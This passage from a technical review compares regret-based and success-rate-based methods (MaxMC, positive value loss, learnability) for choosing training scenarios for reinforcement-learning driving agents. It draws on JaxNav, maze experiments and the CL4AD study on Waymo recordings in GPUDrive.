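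Impossible situations seem most likely with the behaviour study's hostile traffic, since all the cars enter the junction at once. When Rempe and colleagues removed several restraints from STRIVE, many cars attacked together, and many of the resulting scenarios had no solution. A hostile car in the behaviour study still puts a small weight on its own driving, which may discourage it from ramming the student, but nobody checked whether that was enough to keep the scenarios solvable.

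## Choosing among recorded traffic scenarios by regret or by success rate, 2024 to 2026

Neither of the junction studies that used regret counted how many of its generated scenarios were solvable. Recorded traffic seems to avoid unsolvable scenarios, because every recorded car did reach its final position in the recording. The designer then only chooses which recordings the student should practise on. In 2026, a large driving experiment compared several ways of choosing recordings, including by estimated regret and by the student's success rate. The case for using success rates came from 2024 experiments outside driving, with simulated robots and mazes.

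### What the regret scores were selecting

Rutherford and colleagues tested the usual regret scores on JaxNav, in which a simulated wheeled robot must steer around walls to reach a goal. The robot senses its surroundings with a laser scanner and controls its speed and turning rate, so the task is closer to driving than a grid maze. In the single-robot version, the simulation is deterministic and nothing but the robot moves.

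The researchers collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly from those that a student trained with PLR and MaxMC always failed to those it always solved. Among solvable levels, a good regret score should fall as the success rate rises, but MaxMC rose slightly. Positive value loss was a little better at finding levels the student solved only sometimes, but it was so noisy that levels the student had mastered often scored just as high.

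To measure how much a student could still learn from a level, they used learnability,

p(1 − p),

where p is the student's success rate there. The factor p is the chance that an attempt gives the student a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room it has left to improve. The score is 0 for a level that the student never wins or always wins, and it peaks at 0.25 when the student wins half the time. The table gives averages over training for the levels that each method had stored, with a sample of random levels for comparison.

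| Levels | Average learnability | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 69% |
| PLR with positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL with positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
| Selected by learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

The regret-based methods had mostly stored levels that the student could already solve. Learnability was just as low among the 50 highest-scoring levels.

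If every level in the buffer of PLR with MaxMC had a success rate of 84%, average learnability would be about 0.13. It was only 0.02, so the buffer must have combined many levels that the student nearly always solved with a smaller group, perhaps 15%, that it almost never solved. The regret scores had therefore filled the buffer with easy levels, and they had probably left in some impossible ones, since Rutherford and colleagues report that the levels selected by learnability were considerably more often solvable than PLR's.

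These results are evidence against the estimates of regret, but not against regret itself. The researchers also removed every unsolvable level and trained a student on the remaining levels with the highest 1 − p, which exactly equals regret when only success counts and the best policy always succeeds. This student did as well as the one trained on levels selected by learnability. But when the researchers left the unsolvable levels in, selecting by 1 − p performed poorly because it favoured those levels.

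If unsolvable levels are left in, a minimax adversary would also maximise 1 − p, since it is highest where the student does worst. The two versions differed only in whether the impossible levels were removed before selection. This is close to the comparison missing from the racing and junction studies, and it favours regret, provided the designer knows which levels are winnable. However, the evidence comes from a robot among walls, not driving, and the paper gives no figures for the poor result.

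### Success rates at a junction

Rutherford and colleagues used learnability to choose training levels in a method called Sampling for Learnability. In JaxNav, after every 50 learning updates, the student attempts 5,000 random levels without learning from them. The program keeps the 100 levels with the highest learnability and trains the student on those until the next selection.

The resulting student was more reliable than those trained with PLR, ACCEL or domain randomization when each student was tested on the levels it found hardest. Average success over all solvable levels was similar for every method. With four robots on each map, the regret-based methods did not beat domain randomization, while learnability beat them all.

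Each round of selection takes 10 million simulation steps, at up to 2,000 steps per level, compared with about 6.6 million steps of learning before the next round. JaxNav can run thousands of levels at once, so training still took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR and 84 for robust PLR. This much testing would be infeasible in CARLA, where Brunnbauer and colleagues trained their students for 150,000 steps in total.

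When an agent scores 1 for crossing a junction and 0 for anything else, a scenario can have high learnability and low exact regret, or the reverse. The success rates below are invented.

| Junction | Student's success rate | Best possible rate | Exact regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked exit | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Dense traffic, complete beginner | 0% | 85% | 0.85 | 0 |
| Dense traffic, after a few crossings | 5% | 85% | 0.80 | 0.0475 |
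| Dense traffic, after more practice | 50% | 85% | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Erratic traffic | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Traffic that lets half of all drivers through | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

Selecting scenarios by learnability excludes the blocked exit even if no one has identified it as blocked. It also excludes the dense junction until the student has crossed it once, although exact regret there is highest before that first crossing. Even a student that crosses 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, which would give the junction a measured learnability of 0.

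The last row of the table shows a more serious problem for driving. If no one can cross the junction more than half the time, it has the highest possible learnability for a student that already drives perfectly, so training keeps returning to it. Learnability still does less harm at the erratic junction than MaxMC, which gave that junction a score of 0.95. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to tasks that end in success or failure and involve no chance, which excludes traffic with unpredictable drivers.

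Choosing levels by success rate also relies on the student trying to succeed. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, which adopted learnability for a survival game, warns that an agent may ignore a level's goal and collect easier rewards instead. Its success rate then doesn't show whether the level was too hard. The researchers added a large bonus for reaching the goal so that the agent would pursue it. A car that has learned to wait at every junction would cause the same problem, because its success rate would be 0 even where the road was clear.

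Part of the benefit of learnability comes from discarding levels that the agent always fails or always solves. In JaxNav, a score that treated all other levels alike still beat the regret-based methods, though by a smaller margin than learnability did. The success rate at which the score peaked mattered less. A peak at 60% worked slightly better than one at 50%, and performance became poor only when the peak moved to 99%.

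### A better estimate of regret

Mead and colleagues (2026) agree with Rutherford and colleagues about the usual scores, but they try to improve the regret estimate instead of replacing it. Their score, maximised negative advantage, is designed to find opportunities that the student missed.

Suppose a driver starts with a predicted return of 0.3. It reaches a gap where the prediction rises to 0.8, hesitates until the prediction falls to 0.2, and then fails with a return of 0. With no discounting and λ = 1, positive value loss is 0, because the final return was below the prediction at every moment. But reaching the gap showed that a return of 0.8 was possible even for a driver of this ability, so regret is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

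In general, leaving out discounting,

Regret ≥ max over t of [r₀ + … + rₜ₋₁ + V(sₜ)] − V(s₀).

The expression in brackets adds the reward already collected to the reward the student still expects. The best policy could follow the same actions up to the most promising moment and do at least as well from there. The full score averages similar comparisons made from every step of the episode over different time horizons.

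This lower bound holds only if the predictions are accurate and the environment is deterministic. If the prediction fell because an oncoming car happened to speed up, the student made no mistake, and repeating its actions might not bring back the gap. The score could then be too high at a junction where the student has no more to learn, and MaxMC fails in the same way.

Mead and colleagues object that MaxMC can give a hard level a high score only after a good run. Their own score has a similar limit because of their rule for levels that have never been solved, so it does not help the complete beginner at the dense junction.

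Their experiments used mazes, with eight training runs per method. In ordinary mazes, the new score improved both PLR and ACCEL. They then added a key and a locked door, which few random mazes required the student to use. PLR did extremely poorly with MaxMC or positive value loss, but with the new score it was the best of the methods that relied on random levels. Learnability also did poorly, and the researchers suggest this is because it considers only whether the student reached the goal, which discards too much information.

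The best method in the locked-door mazes combined the new score with a learned designer that builds each maze while the student explores it. This designer gets feedback on which part of the maze produced regret, whereas PAIRED's designer gets one reward for the whole maze. The method's lead grew with the size of the training mazes, but training took about four times as long as with PLR. Adapting it to traffic would be difficult, because the designer needs information about which settings affect what the student is about to observe.

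*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a classifier to predict whether a level is feasible, and describes this classifier as an approximation of the best achievable return. This suits tasks in which an agent only has to stay out of danger, because the best possible outcome is then either safe or unsafe. The paper criticises FARR for training a separate evaluator on each level, because a fixed computing budget then forces a choice between accurate regret estimates and a large number of levels.

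### Recordings with one driver in every car

CL4AD, which Koprulu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, applies PLR to recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of real traffic. The students drive in GPUDrive, a simulator that Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024) built to run more than a million steps per second. It represents cars as boxes on a simplified map, which makes it much faster than simulators that draw realistic images.

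Each recording lasts nine seconds. A simulated car starts where the real one did, and its goal is the real car's last recorded position. The simulated car earns a reward of 1 for coming within two metres of the goal and loses 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. The episode continues after a crash, so a car can collect several penalties and still reach its goal. The simulator removes the car when it reaches the goal.

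In this form of self-play, one policy drives all the controlled cars, up to 64 per recording, so the traffic changes whenever the policy learns. The program runs 800 recordings at once and chooses new ones after every 2 million steps, counted across all the cars. Koprulu and colleagues tried seven scores for choosing them.

| Group | Score | A recording scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Absolute-value score from the original PLR | Results differ from the student's predictions in either direction |
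| Regret | Positive value loss | Results exceed the predictions |
| Regret | MaxMC | Predictions are well below the best returns so far |
| Success | Learnability | About half the cars reach their goals |
| Success | Strict learnability | About half the cars reach their goals without crashing or leaving the road |
| Realism | Position difference | Cars are far from their recorded positions |
| Realism | Action difference | Cars steer and accelerate unlike the real drivers |

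The choice among recordings was much less selective than in earlier work. In the 2021 mazes, with β = 0.3, the top-ranked level was about ten times as likely as the second to be replayed based on its score. CL4AD used β = 2 or 4. At β = 4, the top-ranked of 1,000 recordings is only about 1.2 times as likely as the second, and less than six times as likely as the last. Koprulu and colleagues found that this weaker preference for top-ranked recordings worked better, partly because old scores become less accurate each time the shared policy changes.

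### Faster training, measured on short drives

*Lamarck's Driving School* (2026), which uses evolution to adjust the mix of training scenarios, notes that most recorded traffic is common and low-risk. An agent trained on randomly chosen recordings therefore spends much of its time on situations it can already handle. The savings in CL4AD are consistent with this.

With 1,000 training recordings, students trained with PLR reached a 99% success rate a billion steps earlier than students given random recordings, and in 77% less time. If time was proportional to steps, random choice took about 1.3 billion steps and PLR about 0.3 billion. Most of the scores worked well here, but the absolute-value score gave only slightly higher returns than random choice. On a smaller graphics card that could run only 100 recordings at once, PLR still reached 99% success 67% faster.

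With 10,000 recordings, MaxMC and action difference each reduced the interactions needed to reach 99% success by more than 55%. With 80,000, learnability improved sample efficiency by 72%. Calculating the scores added about 1% to training time.

Koprulu and colleagues also tried fixed rules, such as preferring recordings with many cars or fast traffic. With 1,000 recordings, PLR reached the same success rate 66% faster than a preference for dense traffic. That preference offered no advantage with smaller sets of recordings, but with 80,000 it did as well as PLR, even though it did not depend on the student's performance. This weakens the case for regret or success scores at the largest scale, though the comparison is based on only two training runs per method.

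The 99% success rates came from unusually short drives. Waymo withholds most of each public test recording for a motion-prediction contest, leaving only about one second of driving. GPUDrive puts the goal at the end of what remains, so a test car has much less distance to cover than in training and fewer chances to crash. On the full-length training recordings, every score except the absolute-value one again produced the highest returns and success rates, so the faster learning was not just due to the short tests.

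Koprulu and colleagues also appear to have picked PLR's settings by how quickly students succeeded on the test recordings. Random choice has no such settings, so this gave PLR an advantage. But they tried only four combinations per score, and this advantage is unlikely to explain a saving as large as 77%.

Agents trained on randomly chosen recordings can eventually reach a high success rate. The earlier paper *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used the same simulator, chose recordings uniformly at random, and trained for a day on one graphics card. Its cars reached 99.8% of their goals in 10,000 recordings they had not seen in training. That left little room to improve the final success rate, so the main benefit of choosing recordings by score is faster training.

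### Crashes, crowded roads and empty ones

The absolute-value score rose with crashes because it counts results worse than predicted the same way as results better than predicted. When a car is predicted to reach its goal but hits another car, its result falls far below the prediction. The episode continues after the crash, so the car may then run off the road and receive another penalty. The score makes the student replay these recordings, whether or not a better driver could have avoided the crash.

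Positive value loss excludes these shortfalls, but it relies on value predictions that are poor early in training. MaxMC was the most reliable regret score at all three sizes. Koprulu and colleagues attribute this to its use of returns that cars have achieved. They say MaxMC does not depend on accurate value predictions, although it still subtracts a predicted return.

This result differs from JaxNav's, where MaxMC mostly found levels that the robot had already solved. The task may explain the difference. A GPUDrive car receives the positions and speeds of other cars within 50 metres and has a goal at most nine seconds away, so its returns are probably easier to predict than those of a robot exploring a maze with a short-range scanner. Nearly every recorded goal is reachable, so the best return a car has achieved soon becomes a good estimate of the best possible return.

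Self-play can still cause MaxMC to overestimate regret. A car's best return may come from an early episode in which an oncoming car stopped and let it turn. If the shared policy later becomes more assertive, the same turn may no longer be possible, but MaxMC continues to measure regret against the old return. In a training run with 1,000 recordings, only 34 entered MaxMC's top ten at any point, and some dense recordings remained likely to be chosen across several runs. These dense recordings may have been hard but useful, or their best returns may have depended on traffic behavior that no longer occurred. The study did not test which explanation was correct.

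The regret scores increasingly favoured recordings with more cars than average, where a change in one car's behaviour can create new conflicts for the others. As the student improved and failures became rare, the success scores increasingly favoured recordings with few cars. In CL4AD, p is the share of cars in a recording that reach their goals, so one failure lowers p more when there are fewer cars. One failure gives a learnability of 0.25 with two cars (p = 0.5) but only 0.0475 with 20 cars (p = 0.95).

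This differs from JaxNav, where Rutherford and colleagues calculated p(1 − p) separately for each robot on a map and added the results. Suppose a recording has four cars, two that always reach their goals and two whose goals are unreachable. The JaxNav method gives a score of 0, because no car's result varies. CL4AD's method gives p = 0.5 and the maximum score of 0.25, so the student would keep training on a recording from which it could learn nothing. Learnability therefore excludes unwinnable goals in CL4AD only if every car in the recording fails.

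Combining scores may offset some of these biases. Koprulu and colleagues averaged the rankings from MaxMC and strict learnability, and early in training the combination did at least as well as either score alone, possibly because it drew from both crowded and sparse recordings.

### Why the driving did not become more human

Koprulu and colleagues used measures from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a contest for realistic simulated traffic, to compare the final policies with real drivers. The table shows results for students trained on 1,000 recordings, with one policy driving all the cars. Higher scores mean closer agreement with the recordings, except for position error, where lower is better.

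| How recordings were chosen | Overall realism | Position error | Off-road score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real drivers, for reference | 0.832 | 0.00 | 0.999 |
| Random | 0.689 | 10.28 | 0.901 |
| MaxMC | 0.657 | 9.20 | 0.804 |
| Position difference | 0.652 | 9.58 | 0.783 |
| Strict learnability | 0.649 | 9.76 | 0.778 |
| Action difference | 0.631 | 9.40 | 0.724 |
| Learnability | 0.628 | 10.10 | 0.685 |

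Choosing recordings at random produced the most realistic driving overall, ahead of the two scores designed around realism. Those scores gave the student more practice on recordings where it drove unlike a person, but its reward still depended only on reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The extra practice taught it to reach the goal more reliably, by whatever route and speed worked.

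Most of the gap between random choice and the other methods came from the off-road score. Koprulu and colleagues explain that random choice keeps training closer to the mix of situations in the recordings. Real drivers rarely leave the road, so the lower scores may also mean that students trained with the other methods left it more often. Ordinary learnability had the lowest off-road score, which fits this explanation because under that method a car can leave the road on the way and still count as successful.

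Koprulu and colleagues conclude that researchers would have to change the reward to make driving more human. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) instead adds a little human data to self-play. It uses up to 50,000 Waymo recordings and still samples them at random.

### Whether every recorded drive can be won

Cornelisse and colleagues assume that all the cars in a recording can reach their goals together within nine seconds, because the real cars did and the simulated ones could repeat their movements. Recorded scenarios are therefore much more likely to be solvable than randomly generated ones, in which a parked lorry might block the only exit.

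Errors in the map can break the assumption. Kazemkhani and colleagues found that roughly 2% of goals in GPUDrive were unreachable because of mistakes such as a car park exit labelled as an impassable road edge. If these goals were spread evenly, about 18% of recordings with ten cars would contain at least one. To keep them out of training, GPUDrive makes the affected cars repeat their recorded movements, but a car on a fixed path cannot brake for a student that gets in its way.

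Self-play can leave a car with no safe way through a scenario that the real drivers completed. A real driver may have turned left because an oncoming driver slowed down, but in the simulator the same policy drives both cars and may not have learned to yield. Although both cars could still reach their goals by cooperating, the turning car may be unable to turn safely until the other yields. Waiting also makes the goal harder to reach in time, because the goal is wherever the real car was when the recording ended. A student that waits two seconds longer than the real driver has to make up the distance before the nine seconds run out.

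CL4AD also makes the task easier by leaving out pedestrians and cyclists and by removing cars when they reach their goals, which can clear a path for the cars behind.

Results from choosing recordings at random suggest that few winnable recordings become unwinnable in practice. On their training recordings, the cars trained by Cornelisse and colleagues collided in 0.38% of cases, left the road in 0.26%, and failed to reach the goal for other reasons in 0.13%. So at most about 0.8% of the cars had no way to reach their goal without colliding or leaving the road, and a better policy might have found a way for many of the cars that failed.

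Recorded traffic is therefore only a weak test of regret, for the same reason as the racing tracks. If every car can reach its goal cleanly, every best return is 1 before discounting, so the recording with the highest average regret is also the one with the lowest average return. Discounting makes this match less exact, because with γ = 0.99 a goal nine seconds away is worth only about 0.4. Even so, a minimax adversary limited to these recordings, which Koprulu and colleagues did not run, would probably make many of the same choices as a designer with exact regret.

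They also did not generate or edit any scenarios. GPUDrive identifies each recording only by a number, so a designer like PAIRED's would first need a way to describe traffic that it could build from. Koprulu and colleagues plan to try ACCEL with an editor that moves or adds cars, or changes their speeds and goals. They specify that the edited scene must remain drivable, but there would be no recording of a real driver getting through it.
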